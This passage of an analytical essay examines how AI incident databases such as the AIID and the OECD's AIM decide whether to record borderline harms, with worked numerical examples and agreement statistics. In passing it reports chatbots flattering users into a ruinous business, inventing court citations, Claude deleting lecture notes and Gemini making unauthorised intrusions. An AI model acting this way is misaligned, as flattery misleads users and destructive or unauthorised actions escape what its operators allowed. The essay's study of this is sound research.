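A failure also loses news value as it becomes familiar. Galtung and Ruge expected regular and repetitive events to attract much less attention than unexpected ones, and research on protest offers some support. Earl and colleagues describe an argument that demonstrations in the United States became less newsworthy after the 1970s because they had turned into a routine part of politics.

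Changes in news coverage could greatly distort a database. For example, lawyers using chatbots might submit a steady ten invented court cases a month to judges for three years. If reporters covered eight of every ten in the first year, when the problem was new, but one in ten by the third, a database built from their articles would show a fall from 96 cases a year to 12. A reader might conclude that chatbots had become far more reliable.

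Once a failure is common, a newspaper may also replace individual reports with one article about the trend. AIM could store that article as a composite narrative, leaving a single record for dozens of separate events. Borderline conduct seems especially likely to be undercounted this way. A fatal crash can still be news when it is the fiftieth of its kind, because somebody has died. Chatbots that flatter their users may get one feature article, after which flattery may seem too normal to report.

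News attention can also increase even when AI systems behave as before. Galtung and Ruge thought that a subject tends to stay in the news once it makes headlines, even if later events are smaller. Newspapers in Madison were more likely to report protests on an issue when legislators were fighting over it. By the same logic, a parliamentary debate about children and chatbots would make an editor more interested in a family's complaint that had seemed too uncertain a month earlier. Court cases can revive a story long after the event, sometimes after the company has changed the product.

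Database editors also add delays. The AI Incident Database's roundup for summer 2026, for example, includes chatbot harms that the press had reported earlier. A jump in the number of records can therefore reflect a change in the technology, in reporters' interests, or in what an editor had time to process.

### When the dispute is the story

Some unclear cases receive heavy coverage because people disagree about them. When Harcup and O'Neill revised their list of news values in 2016, they added conflict, which includes controversies and arguments, and drama, which includes court cases. They also added shareability, and quoted an editor who said that people most often share "stuff that makes you laugh and stuff that makes you angry". A grieving family's accusation against a technology company could make people angry whether or not it is correct.

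This helps explain why lawsuits over chatbots and suicide have attracted so much attention. It may be impossible to establish what part a chatbot played in a death, but the filing of a lawsuit is a clear event, with a date, a named family, a named company and a document to quote. Reporters can cover the family's allegations and the company's denial without deciding what caused the death.

A recognisable victim can apparently make an AI failure as newsworthy as a named company can. Richards and colleagues found that some of the strongest demands for a response and for new laws followed AIID incidents with no known developer or deployer, most of which involved deepfakes. In these cases, the public may know who appears in the images but not who made them.

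Controversy most helps a failure become news when people agree on the facts but disagree about whether anyone did wrong. The job cuts at Qantas set a large employer against unions and politicians, all willing to talk to reporters. Their disagreement made the story more interesting, and newspapers could report it without deciding who was right.

Doubt about what caused a harm is a greater obstacle to news coverage. News outlets usually cover such cases only when the harm is as grave as the one in the Seattle epilepsy case.

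A famous name may be enough to make an incident news even when it is unclear whether anyone was harmed, as with the law professor whose lecture notes Claude deleted. A newspaper probably would not have covered a student who lost a term's notes to an obscure app and then recovered them.

Controversy is least useful when nobody knows about an incident, as when job applicants are scored secretly. Even known incidents may not cause controversy. Richards and colleagues found cases in the AIID where they would have expected it but saw none.

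The AIID also counts an incident once, no matter how many reports cover it. The most heavily covered incident in the data that Richards and colleagues used had 58 reports. A few famous lawsuits can make disputed chatbot cases seem well documented while thousands of less dramatic ones go unrecorded.

The man with the café may have the best chance of making the news if a reporter is already writing about chatbots that flatter their users and needs an opening example.

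## The AI Incident Database's rules for admitting an event

If a reporter does use the café story and a volunteer submits the article to the AI Incident Database (AIID), an editor must decide whether it describes an incident, an issue or something outside the database's scope. The AIID's *About* page lists only two incident editors, Daniel Atherton and Sean McGregor, who also wrote the rules. Version 2 of their guide, dated 1 October 2026, reduces the decision to five questions.

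### The five questions

Atherton and McGregor expect an incident to pass on all five. Each question rules out some kinds of doubt and accepts others.

| Question | Doubt that keeps a case out | Doubt that an editor can accept |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a specific event? | Nobody can point to an occurrence or a traceable series of them | Whether the alleged event really happened |
| Is an AI system identifiable? | Whether AI was involved at all | Which model it was, and who made it |
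| Did the AI system help cause the harm? | Whether AI was more than part of the background | How much other causes contributed |
| Is there harm or a credible near harm? | Whether anyone suffered more than ordinary inconvenience | How grave or lasting the harm was |
| Is the evidence adequate? | Whether any source supports the essential facts | Whether the source is right, if the record can express the doubt |

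The first question excludes forecasts, trends and general criticism of a product, but nobody has to prove that the event took place. So the database can include the claim that Eightfold AI's tools secretly scored job applicants, which identifies a company, a practice and a group of people.

The rule on identifying an AI system is stricter about whether AI was involved than about which system it was. Atherton and McGregor warn that a detection tool's result may not be enough to state as fact that a video is AI-generated. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, editors may reclassify or remove the record. Even so, *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) found seven incidents in which it was unclear whether anybody had used generative AI, out of 499 drawn from the AIID and AIAAIC, a similar repository of AI, algorithmic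 and automation incidents and controversies. In some such cases the uncertainty itself causes harm, as when somebody is falsely accused of cheating.

To judge causation, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The system need not be the main cause. If a company's AI project leaks employee data because of misconfigured access controls, the case is out of scope, because AI was the purpose of the project but played no part in the leak. The café case is harder, because nobody can know what the man would have done without the chatbot. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* acknowledges that such questions may be impossible to answer.

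McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) wrote in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that most decisions depend on whether someone alleges that the case meets the stricter definition of an incident. If a man tells a reporter that he would have kept his job but for a chatbot, an editor can record that the chatbot allegedly contributed to his losing it. If he says he can't tell, his account may be more accurate, but the editor has less basis for recording an incident. The test therefore favours cases with a confident accuser, such as a family that has filed a lawsuit, over cases in which the victim is unsure or doesn't know that anything happened.

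None of the five questions is about whether anyone did wrong. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to include harm whether it was accidental, negligent, malicious or produced by an institution. Disagreements about values can still affect the decision because editors must judge what counts as a harm.

### When a failure causes no harm

If a chatbot invents a precedent and the lawyer who asked for it notices while drafting her brief, Atherton and McGregor would normally treat the mistake as a product error or an issue. The same mistake becomes an incident if she files the brief in court, and it can remain one even if she soon corrects the filing.

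The number of these records therefore depends on how carefully lawyers check their drafts as well as on how often chatbots invent citations. If chatbots give lawyers 1,000 invented citations a month and the lawyers catch 95% of them, 50 reach a judge. If a better model cuts the inventions to 500, but lawyers trust it more and catch only 80%, 100 reach a judge, and the number of recorded incidents could double even though the chatbots make fewer errors.

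Similarly, an event counts as a near harm only if whatever prevented the harm was independent of the AI system. When a factory robot begins to swing its arm dangerously, editors can record a near harm if a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the abnormal movement and shuts itself down. They can also record one when a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a voice-cloning scammer, provided that a source documents what happened.

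Without the rule, every emergency stop and every chatbot refusal might qualify as a near harm, even though the system worked as intended. But the rule also hides failures that safeguards catch. A robot arm might malfunction 100 times in a year. If its own sensors stop it 95 times, workers stop it four times and it injures somebody once, at most five of the malfunctions could become incidents. If better sensors stop it 99 times, the maximum falls to one. The workers are safer, but an engineer who looked only at the records might conclude that the arm itself malfunctioned less often.

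Aviation defines an incident more broadly. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* explains that an aviation incident is an event that substantially raises the risk of an accident, such as a small cockpit fire that is quickly put out. Under the AIID's near-harm rule, whether the fire qualifies could depend on whether a pilot or the aircraft's own extinguisher put it out.

A system that stops itself can still cause an incident if it has already done harm. Atherton and McGregor count actual unauthorised access by an AI system as an incident, so the database would probably admit Gemini's three intrusions despite Google's argument that Gemini had stopped before doing further damage.

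A false or offensive chatbot reply also has to have consequences to count as an incident. Editors look for signs such as reliance on the reply, repeated harmful interaction, psychological injury or the disclosure of private information. The man with the café relied on the chatbot's encouragement for months and lost $60,000, so his case could qualify. If another 999 people received the same encouragement and ignored it, none of their conversations would qualify. For this kind of borderline conduct, the AIID records what some users did next but not how often the chatbot behaved that way.

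### What the rules let in

The AIID accepts more than obvious or serious failures. Editors need an allegation of harm, but a court or regulator need not have confirmed it. If a company settles a lawsuit without admitting fault, editors can keep the record and continue to describe the wrongdoing as alleged.

The harm can also be small. Atherton and McGregor say a corrected court filing, an unjustified account suspension or temporary damage to someone's reputation may qualify. They warn editors against setting the threshold so high that only severe injuries qualify or so low that every software defect does.

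The threshold for a "serious incident" under the European Union's AI Act is much higher. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) quotes the law as requiring an outcome such as a death, serious harm to health or property, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. A corrected court filing would probably not qualify. Mengesha and colleagues think the EU definition leaves out many harms that are serious by a common-sense standard.

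The AIID's exclusions are also presumptions, so editors may depart from a rule when applying it strictly would make a record less accurate or less fair to the evidence. Editors who are unsure where a report belongs are instructed to preserve it and seek editorial review. The site also invites people to submit doubtful cases so that shared criteria can develop from those examples.

The database seems to be less strict in practice than its written rules. The guide has a presumption against admitting failures that occurred only in testing and claims about patterns that can't be broken down into specific events. Yet half of the 12 AIID matches that Mengesha and colleagues found for chatbots and self-harm in 2025 were safety tests or composite narratives. Editors admitted these records before version 2 appeared, so the editors may have been following older rules or making exceptions.

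The written rules are lenient about how serious a harm was and whether an allegation is true, but stricter about whether someone can describe a particular event with an identifiable consequence. It is unclear how many borderline cases this excludes, because neither version 2 of the guide nor the 2022 proposal reports how many submissions editors reject. Researchers could test this directly by giving several editors the same mix of clear and unclear cases and comparing their decisions.

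### How rejected reports became "issues"

The preference for events dates from 2018, when the database began as a spreadsheet. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a presentation to a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, McGregor (2026) recalled that the founders chose to call their entries "incidents" because "accidents" and "failures" did not cover deliberate harm, and "hazards" and "vulnerabilities" were "not event-y".

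The first systematic search applied a similar preference. According to the AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, research assistant Sam Yoon searched Google using keywords from two existing lists, read promising links in the first three pages of results, and left out cases that were hypothetical or academic or that had caused no real harm.

By November 2022 the AIID held more than 300 incidents, and its review queue had a backlog of reports that did not fit the definition. McGregor, Paeth and Lam gave three examples in their announcement. One article described an AI "prosecutor" in China that could supposedly press charges with 97% accuracy, but no harm had happened yet. Another warned about deepfakes in online relationships but gave no specific case. A third showed that small changes to street signs could fool recognition software, though nobody had exploited the weakness.

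McGregor and colleagues describe a harder example in their paper of the same name. They had received at least nine reports about facial recognition systems that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints, but held them back until someone could point to a Palestinian whom the software had misidentified. One known error would have been enough to create an incident and attach all the reports to it. But travellers may never learn that guards stopped them because of a false match, so this condition made the record depend on information that the affected people might not have.

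The editors could instead have treated the system's existence as an infringement of Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination, but people who disagree about the checkpoints would disagree about that too. McGregor and colleagues also saw a problem with causation. Palestinians might argue that the human guards would still impose harm without the software, in which case the harm would not depend on the AI system, as the test requires.

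Their solution was a second category, the AI issue, for an alleged harm "that has yet to occur or be detected". They modelled it on computer security, which separates a known weakness from an exposure it causes, and on aviation, which separates accidents from less serious incidents. They also hoped that a category with no presumption of harm would encourage disclosure. If governments began to punish companies for hiding incidents, a company could report a doubtful case first and settle its classification later.

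The same proposal covered repeated failures. If the checkpoint software misidentified 500 people, filing 500 separate incidents would take editors a lot of time. McGregor and colleagues suggested filing later cases as variants of the first when they involved the same system, had the same causes and produced similar harm. They expected variants to be especially useful for text and image generators, which can produce thousands of similar failures.

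The issue category brought the backlog into the database, where users can search issues and incidents together. The size of the category is unclear. The 2022 announcement mentioned a "growing list" without a number, and version 2 of the guide gives no total.

Analysts seem to make little use of issues. Li and colleagues limited their study to incidents, which they defined as single events, and Mengesha and colleagues also counted matching incidents. TIME's figures on the growth of AI harm were counts of incidents too. An editor who files a case as an issue therefore keeps it searchable, but the case will probably be missing from the statistics.

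The category also combines two different situations. The altered street signs might cause a crash one day, whereas the checkpoint software might already have misidentified people without outsiders knowing. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* says that issues are often "incidents waiting to happen", which fits the signs better than the checkpoints. It also announced a plan to harmonise issues with the OECD's hazards, though version 2 of the guide still uses the term "issue".

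### Harms that cannot be traced to one event

Atherton and McGregor tell editors to treat a statistical disparity as an issue, rather than an incident, until someone can identify the underlying incidents. For example, a bank's software might approve 60% of loan applicants from one district and 66% of equally creditworthy applicants from elsewhere. If 10,000 people in the first district apply, about 600 miss out on loans they would otherwise have received, but nobody can identify them.

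Suppose one applicant from the district claims the software refused her because of her postcode. She may be wrong, since the software also refused about a third of applicants from elsewhere. But she can supply a name, a date and a decision, so her complaint could become an incident. The study of 10,000 decisions is much better evidence of discrimination, yet it may get the lesser status under the rules.

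The boundary isn't entirely fixed, and editors might reasonably disagree about it, because the guide also allows an incident to involve an identifiable group of people who were subject to a consequential decision. An editor could argue that a study of one named bank over a known period describes such a group, but a survey of the whole lending market does not.

Li and colleagues note that both of their source repositories define an incident as a single event, and that AIAAIC also requires it to be "sudden". They conclude that harms which accumulate gradually, without one precipitating event, are unlikely to appear in either. Their examples include global warming and the loss of human creativity and critical thinking, which researchers can only measure over months or years.

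This omission could be large. Suppose a homework app gives 10 pupils the wrong exam date, and each loses 50 marks. The app also encourages 100,000 pupils to practise a little less, and each loses one mark. The second fault leads to 200 times as many lost marks as the first (100,000 against 500), but no pupil or parent would notice it, so only the wrong dates are likely to produce an incident.

The AIID is more flexible about time than Li and colleagues suggest, because its guide allows a traceable series of occurrences as well as a single one. It includes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* notes that it is unclear when the algorithm's faulty parts came into use or when the harm to families ended. But the victims were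 identifiable, many of their children went into foster care, and the government resigned. A slow harm with such visible consequences is easier to record than one that affects each person in a large population only slightly.

Sometimes a gradual harm enters a database because somebody reacts to it. Li and colleagues describe magazines that closed their online submission portals because they received so many poor AI-generated submissions. No single bad story would have been worth recording, but the closures were events that reporters could cover and database editors could record.

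Omitting gradual harms may also affect conclusions about who suffers from AI. Li and colleagues found that most of their 499 incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as the targets of deepfakes. They acknowledge that cumulative harms, including psychological addiction, isolation and weaker critical thinking, may fall largely on users. Leaving out these harms could therefore explain some of the difference they found between users and bystanders, though their data can't show how much.

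The AIID's treatment of harms to society that might be impossible to observe in any individual has shifted. In 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* reported that the AIID indexed such harms. In Incident 348, for example, YouTube allegedly recommended election fraud content disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. It was unclear whether the recommendations had directly harmed any viewer. Version 2 of the guide seems to classify a purely statistical finding of this kind as an issue rather than an incident, although it still allows a social system to be the harmed party. If editors apply the newer rule, similar findings about recommendation software may stop adding to the incident count even though the software behaves as before.

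### Are strict rules justified?

One argument for requiring a specific event is that it makes records easier to compare. If every record has a date, an AI system and a harmed party, a user can search for all the cases involving delivery robots and read them side by side. An article about general unease with robots would add little to that comparison.

The rule does not make incidents comparable in size, however. Mengesha and colleagues found that some AIID entries cover hundreds of instances of a harm while others cover one. In their search on chatbots and self-harm, the two matching incidents from 2024 represented two cases, while the 12 from 2025 represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025. Counting incidents gives a sixfold increase, but counting estimated cases gives an increase of at least 5,000-fold. Composite narratives caused much of this difficulty, so enforcing the event rule more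 strictly would help. Campaigns and other series would still vary greatly in size.

Editors' limited time is a better argument. By May 2026 the AIID held 6,173 reports, which McGregor described to the workshop as 6,173 debates. The AIID lists two people as incident editors, so a long investigation of one ambiguous case would leave less time for many others. This is a reason to simplify how editors handle doubtful cases, but it doesn't show that those cases matter less.

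Strict rules also protect the database's credibility. Thousands of people may complain when a chatbot goes offline for an hour, but counting every outage would reveal little about harm. McGregor noted that records of failures can serve as evidence in product liability claims, which makes collecting them politically difficult. A company could more easily dismiss a database that treated every suspicion as an incident. The need for credibility justifies leaving out routine inconvenience and speculation, but it is a much weaker reason to give a careful study of loan decisions a lower status than one applicant's untested complaint.

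The best defence is the database's purpose, which *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* presents as helping people find out what can go wrong when they deploy a system. A product manager designing video recommendations for children can learn from the time YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate content. A social network preparing to launch automatic translation can read about a user police arrested after software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Neither needs to know how often such failures happen, and a fiftieth example would teach them little more than the first few.

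For this purpose, it matters more if the rules exclude a whole type of failure than if they exclude repeated examples of a familiar one. The designer of a study app would want to know that constant praise can make pupils practise less, but if the effect is too small to notice in any one child, there may never be an incident to learn from. The designer could still learn about the effect from an issue, if someone had studied the problem and the designer thought to search beyond incidents.

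McGregor also founded the database with a statistical use in mind. In his 2020 paper, he complained that researchers could not track AI incidents across a whole population, and gave the changing rate of incidents in policing as an example. The current guide warns against treating counts as comparative safety rates without exposure data and an account of coverage bias. A few good examples may be enough to prevent a repeated mistake, but measuring a trend also requires knowing which failures the admission rules left out.

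## How software and annotators classify unclear events

When editors at the AI Incident Database (AIID) are unsure about a report, they can set it aside and ask a colleague. The published method for the OECD's monitor, AIM, has no equivalent step. AIM's software labels each news event an incident, a hazard or unrelated, with no label for uncertain cases.

### From news article to AIM record

Suppose a newspaper runs its feature on flattering chatbots, opening with the man and his failed café, and several others follow it up. According to the OECD, AIM's software would process the coverage in five steps:

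1. Event Registry, the news platform that supplies AIM, groups articles about the same happening into an event. It passes on events tagged with AI-related concepts, such as machine learning, facial recognition or self-driving cars.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, uses Event Registry's summary to discard events that seem to involve no incident or hazard. A larger model, GPT-4o, then classifies the rest.
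3. The models repeat the process for each article, using its text. The event takes the most common label among its articles, and AIM drops it if no article describes an incident or hazard.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the type and severity of harm. It works from three articles by different outlets, chosen by how highly the outlets rank in their own countries.
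5. The software finds the ten existing records with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, AIM creates a new record.

The OECD reports that AIM's software processes about 1,000 AI-related events a day. It gives two figures for how many become records, about 10 a day and 30 a day. AIM's recent growth fits the higher figure, so the software rejects roughly 97% of events. Many of the rejected events are presumably product launches and business news.

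An unclear case can drop out at several points. A report of a surgical injury that mentions only a "navigation system" might never receive an AI tag. GPT-4o mini then receives only the summary, which might describe a feature article as a piece about chatbot manners and leave out the café it mentions. If GPT-4o mini discards the event, the larger model never processes it.

If the café case does reach GPT-4o, neither of the two remaining labels fits well. The man has already lost his $60,000, so his case is more than a hazard, but calling it an incident means accepting that the chatbot led to the loss, which is disputed. The model has to choose one label, and the finished record doesn't show how close the decision was.

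Voting among the articles also hides disagreement. If three of five articles point to an incident and two to a hazard, the event gets the same label as if all five had agreed. Voting protects AIM against one badly written article, but it works less well when newspapers copy each other. Eight papers might reprint an agency story blaming the chatbot and outvote two whose reporters discovered that the man's brother had been urging him for years to open a café.

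### The change of method in November 2024

Before November 2024, AIM used an older kind of machine learning. OECD's *Event Registry data* explains that the software looked for a sentence in which an AI incident linked two named entities. A sentence about a fatal Tesla crash could qualify by naming the company and its Autopilot system, or Autopilot and the man who died. An article that referred only to "an accountant" and "a chatbot" would have been much harder for the software to identify. The method therefore suited events in which reporters could name the product and the victim.

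Its developers tested it on 245 incidents and 94 other events that they had chosen to resemble incidents. The software found 90% of the real incidents (its recall), and 89% of the events it labelled as incidents were real ones (its precision). These figures imply that it found about 220 incidents but also accepted about 27 of the 94 lookalikes, or 29%. It was therefore good at recognising incidents but much less reliable at rejecting events that fell just outside the definition. It chose the correct severity of harm 76% of the time and the correct type of harm only 57% of the time.

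The OECD gives no equivalent test results for the current method. Newer language models may well do better, but nobody outside the project can tell how they handle unclear cases.

The definition also changed. The older method covered "unexpected or unintended" events, including deviations from expected performance that might compromise a system's safety or fairness. The current definition requires harm or a plausible route to it, and covers deliberate use. The OECD has said since at least September 2025 that it is reprocessing records from before November 2024 with the new method. Until it reports that it has finished, differences between older and newer records may partly reflect the change of software.

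### One event, several records

AIM's software runs every day and collects articles about an event for four days. The OECD acknowledges that the software is likely to misclassify later articles as separate events. Comparing summaries at the last step should catch some of these duplicates, but only if the new summary resembles the old one and o3-mini links the two.

Mengesha and colleagues expect the four-day limit to noticeably affect AIM's counts, because articles about an incident often appear months or years after it. If a teenager dies in March after long conversations with a chatbot, his parents might sue in June and settle the following January, and AIM could record the death three times. News coverage of a delivery robot hitting a bus shelter usually ends within a day or two, so AIM is more likely to record it only once.

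Some disputed cases can become more prominent in AIM than clear-cut ones because arguments about causation keep producing news. Because of duplicates and composite narratives, Mengesha and colleagues' 77 AIM matches for chatbots and self-harm in 2025 came down to three cases. Their eight matches for 2024 came down to one.

The AIID has fewer duplicates because its editors add later lawsuits to the original incident. But Hoffmann (2025) notes in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that some AIID incident IDs also combine related incidents that the media presented as one story.

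### Vague stories and borderline conduct

Because the OECD's AIM accepts hazards and composite narratives, it contains many records in which no particular AI system has harmed a particular person. One record, titled "Warnings of Potential Global Asset Collapse Due to Advanced AI", is about former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The AIID's rules would probably exclude it because it is a forecast.

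Vague stories in AIM don't necessarily make up for the AIID's preference for clear-cut harms, because a vague story may not involve borderline conduct. In the record about asset collapse, for example, no AI system has done anything that people could disagree about.

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations about money in a month, and in 20,000 of them it encourages the user to take a risk that some financial advisers would defend and others would condemn. A researcher with access to the conversations could ask several advisers to judge a random sample of 200 of the 20,000. AIM might have one record, based on an article in which an economist warns that chatbots make people reckless. That record would include none of the 20,000 conversations, and it would not exist if no journalist had written about the problem.

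Hazards aren't necessarily borderline either. For example, the facts of the failed cyberattacks on the two Greek ministries aren't in doubt. AIM's broad scope helps policy analysts find emerging worries, but it doesn't sample AI behavior that nobody writes about.

### How CSET codes harm

After a database accepts a case, researchers often label the type of harm, its severity and its cause, which is called coding or annotation. This step can filter the records again, because analysts may leave out cases that don't fit a label.

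The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, developed one of the main coding schemes for the AIID. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) divide harm into two types. Tangible harm is material, so a third party can observe and verify it. It includes injury, financial loss and property damage. Intangible harm, such as distress, discrimination or loss of trust, usually can't be observed directly, though its consequences sometimes can. Hoffmann and Frase state that tangible harm is inherently easier to detect and that data about it are more consistent.

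They reached this view after annotating roughly 100 incidents over about a year. Annotators agreed most often about deaths and disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one case, a Scottish football club used an AI-powered camera to follow the ball, but the camera kept following a referee's bald head instead. Some people might call this an inconvenience, while others might say the referee or the fans suffered emotional distress.

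CSET counts even scraped skin as tangible harm, so the distinction between tangible and intangible harm doesn't depend on severity. It also doesn't match the distinction between clear-cut harms and borderline conduct. The café owner's $60,000 loss is tangible, but the chatbot's part in it is debatable. A deepfake nude of a schoolgirl causes mostly intangible harm, but few people would deny that it harms her or that AI was involved. CSET's statement about consistency therefore concerns doubt about whether harm occurred much more than doubt about what caused it.

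For tangible harm, CSET distinguishes between harm events, near misses and issues. Hoffmann and Frase imagine a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light because of the angle of the sun. If the car hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near miss. If the junction is empty, the failure is an issue, because the same fault could injure someone later.

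CSET doesn't make these distinctions for intangible harm. Hoffmann and Frase explain that the line between actual and potential harm is less clear there, and that reports in the AIID often lack the detail needed to draw it. This avoids guessing from poor information, but researchers who want only harms that definitely occurred can't select them among cases of discrimination or misinformation, as they can among injuries and financial losses. The simplest way for them to get a dataset of only definite harms is to leave out intangible harm.

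The choice of categories has a similar effect. CSET's scheme for the AIID records three kinds of intangible harm: detrimental content, unequal treatment based on a protected characteristic, and harm to rights or democratic norms. CSET chose these partly because coders could assess them with enough certainty, and also because they were fairly common in the AIID and of interest to policymakers. Hoffmann and Frase recognise that psychological harm and invasions of privacy matter too, but leave them for possible inclusion in later editions.

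Coders can also hide doubt by using a default label. Hoffmann sorted incidents by whether someone had intended the harm and found that many fell between accident and intention. For example, a company might have neglected an obvious risk without wanting anyone to suffer. Since outsiders rarely know how a company made its decisions, she labeled these cases unintentional unless there was evidence otherwise. She states this assumption, but someone who uses only the totals can't tell how many harms were labeled unintentional by default.

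### What 44 "unclear" cases might mean

The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page shows that, in an early round of CSET coding, coders marked 41 of 100 incidents as having caused harm, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear or unknown. Editors had already accepted all 100 cases as incidents.

An event may be unclear because the news coverage gives too little detail. An article might say that a shop's security robot knocked over a child without saying whether the child was hurt. Anyone who had been there would know, so better reporting would remove the doubt. An event may also be unclear because the conduct was borderline. Annotators might know exactly what a football camera did and still disagree about whether it harmed the referee.

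Coders marked the severity of harm as unclear in only 16 of the 100 incidents, so they must have rated severity in at least 28 of the 44 incidents in which they couldn't say whether harm had occurred. They could do this because the scale also covered harm that had nearly occurred. Those reports apparently contained enough information to judge how bad the harm was or could have been, which suggests that thin reporting doesn't fully explain why coders were unsure whether harm had occurred.

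But the 28 may not have been borderline. Coders rated the harm as negligible in 46 of the 100 incidents, and may have chosen that rating whenever a report mentioned nothing serious. The labels shown for the question about harm also don't include "no harm", so a coder who was sure that an AI system had embarrassed its maker and hurt nobody might have chosen "unclear" instead. CSET did define "unclear" for a separate question about intent, and coders chose it in 24 cases, but that definition combines two different problems, contradictory evidence and insufficient evidence.

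The 44% figure may not apply to the rest of the database either. CSET created this coding scheme in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Hoffmann also acknowledges that the incidents CSET first coded with its later framework were not a random sample. To find out what "unclear" meant, researchers could give the 44 cases to new coders and ask whether more facts would resolve the uncertainty.

### Doubts that more facts may not settle

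*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, a wider review of more than 750 incidents in the AIID, suggests that both explanations are partly right. It describes four recurring difficulties. Some harms have no clear beginning or end, some failures happen many times, some harms affect society without visibly harming any individual, and some facts are missing.

Disinformation campaigns can be unclear in several ways at once. The AIID has a separate incident for a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, because reporters covered it in enough detail. Other incidents each cover a whole Russian campaign in Latin America or Europe. These campaigns changed over time and crossed borders, and journalists often merged many individual falsehoods into a single account.

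Repeated car crashes are similarly hard to classify. Two Teslas might crash for different reasons, one by braking suddenly on a motorway and the other by misreading a sign. But reports often omit the technical details that would distinguish them, and an investigation may group a dozen crashes together. An annotator can therefore be certain that each crash happened without knowing whether they had the same cause.

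The paper distinguishes between missing information that is unavailable, such as logs a company has but won't publish, and missing information that is unattainable, such as logs that were never kept or were destroyed. A law could require a company to hand over the logs it has, but it couldn't recover the others, so even mandatory reporting would leave some records uncertain.

The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, a scheme for recording why AI systems fail, lets coders preserve uncertainty by marking each technical explanation as "known" or "potential". Coders also save the relevant passage from the report and their reasons. Another expert can later upgrade a potential cause to a known one, or downgrade it. At the time of the paper describing the taxonomy, coders had applied it to 188 incidents.

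The review doesn't report how many of the 750 incidents had each difficulty, so readers can't use it to estimate how common ambiguity is. They also can't use it to study the cases that editors turned away.

### How often do people agree?

If records contain real ambiguity, people who code them separately should often disagree. Researchers usually measure this with Cohen's kappa, which shows how much more often two people agree than they would by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. If *A* is the share of cases on which they agree and *E* is the share expected by chance,

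kappa = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

For example, two coders might each mark half of 100 records as harmful and give 80 of the records the same label. They would have agreed on about 50 by chance, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6.

Mengesha and colleagues asked people to judge whether AIID records matched two descriptions, one about injuries or damage involving autonomous vehicles and one about chatbots and self-harm. Agreement between pairs of people averaged a kappa of 0.56 for vehicles and 0.68 for chatbots. If chatbot cases were harder to classify, one would expect agreement on them to be lower.

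Annotators largely agreed on whether the harmful event matched the description, with a kappa of 0.80 for vehicles and 0.87 for chatbots. They agreed less on whether the record concerned the right subject (0.67 for vehicles and 0.51 for chatbots). The vehicle question, for instance, covered only cars above a certain level of automation, and a news story may not make the level clear. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to have been about what the category covered rather than about harm.

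Only three people judged the vehicle records and four the chatbot records, so the difference between 0.56 and 0.68 could easily be due to chance. All the records had also passed the AIID's admission rules. People might agree well about a chatbot case that led to a death and a lawsuit, but not about the thousands of conversations that never became incidents.

Identifying a work task in a news story requires less judgement than deciding whether someone suffered harm, and this narrower question can produce better agreement. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) used a language model to identify which of 171 work tasks were involved in 286 incidents. Two researchers checked the model's answers independently and reached a kappa of 0.89. The model scored 0.76 against the answers they agreed on after discussion. Its errors were mainly plausible tasks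 from the wrong industry.

Two coders could also agree on every fact of an event and still label it differently because they define "AI incident" differently. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* listed six 2024 entries from the AIAAIC repository and concluded that three might not count as AI incidents under some definitions. One of the three concerned scientific journals that had published papers with AI-generated introductions.

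### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

Human coding is slow, so a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses language models to classify incidents in the AIID. The tool first summarises the reports and identifies the type of risk (Mylius, 2025, *Scalable AI Incident Classification*). It then rates the severity of harm in ten categories using only the extracted facts, because commentary in the original articles had led to mistakes.

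In spot-checks, the software's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in roughly 20% of incidents. Differences were more common in categories that depended on the wording of a report than in those coders could count or measure. Some differences were much larger, and Mylius traced some of these to sparse or inconsistent reports. This is some evidence that software makes more mistakes when the information is unclear, though he describes the checks as preliminary.

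MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tested the approach more formally, but on only ten incidents. Two experts coded them separately and then discussed their differences to produce agreed answers. Before the discussion, their kappa was 0.31 for severity of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act. (MIT used a weighted version of kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.)

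Several language models matched or exceeded the experts' level of agreement on severity, but that level was low (0.31), so a model could reach it and still often differ from the agreed rating. On the EU risk levels, four of the eight models agreed with the experts less often than chance. After MIT clarified the instructions, the best model reached the human level on all five classification schemes in the study. MIT had developed and tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents, so the model may do worse on others.

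The study doesn't show whether the software favours clear-cut harms. Of the errors on EU risk levels, 43% were too high and 57% were too low, and MIT didn't compare results for clear and unclear cases. On its tracker page, MIT advises users to treat patterns in the data as indicative and to check them with further analysis.

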